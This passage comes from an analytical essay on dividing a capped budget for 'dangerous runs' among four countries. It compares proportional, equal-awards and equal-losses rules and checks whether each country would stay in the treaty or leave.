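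A mistake about A would also be worse than a mistake about D. Folmer and Norde look for ways to divide fishery profits that keep an agreement stable as more countries join. Here the danger is that one country's exit leads others to leave. Suppose the treaty sets the reserve at 5 and A leaves. If A can then carry out the dangerous run by itself, the cap no longer protects anyone, and the other countries' safety values fall to zero. B has 21 units inside the treaty and could have 30 outside after the penalty, so it leaves too. D has 5.8 inside and could have 7 outside, so it also leaves. Only C stays, because it would do no better outside.

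If D leaves on its own, by contrast, it has 12 units outside the cap, and the other three probably carry on. This is a reason to risk making the reserve too small rather than too large while A cannot be punished. It is an uncomfortable reason, because it gives the benefit of the doubt to the country that could do the most harm.

### The same test at 60 units

If the penalty returns to 5 for everyone and the cap falls to 60, A and B still need 60 and 18 units. That is 78 in all, so no division of the smaller budget could meet both needs. But governments would be unlikely to accept such a cut unless they had become more afraid. If that fear doubled each country's safety value, A would need only 35 units and B would need 6.

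The proportional rule gives A 42 units and B 12, and everyone stays. Equal awards gives A 30 units, 5 fewer than it needs to stay. Equal losses gives B 5 units, one fewer than it needs, so B leaves. D stays under all three rules, even though the rival's offer of 12 units is still open, because it now values the protection at 10.

The size of each country's reserve depends on whether the treaty sets it as a fixed number of units or as a share of the budget. With a fixed reserve of 5 units per country, A would get 33 units in total and would leave. If the treaty had instead promised each country 5 per cent of the budget, each reserve would have shrunk to 3 units under the cap. A would get 36.6 units, B 12.6, C 7.3 and D 3.5, and all four would stay.
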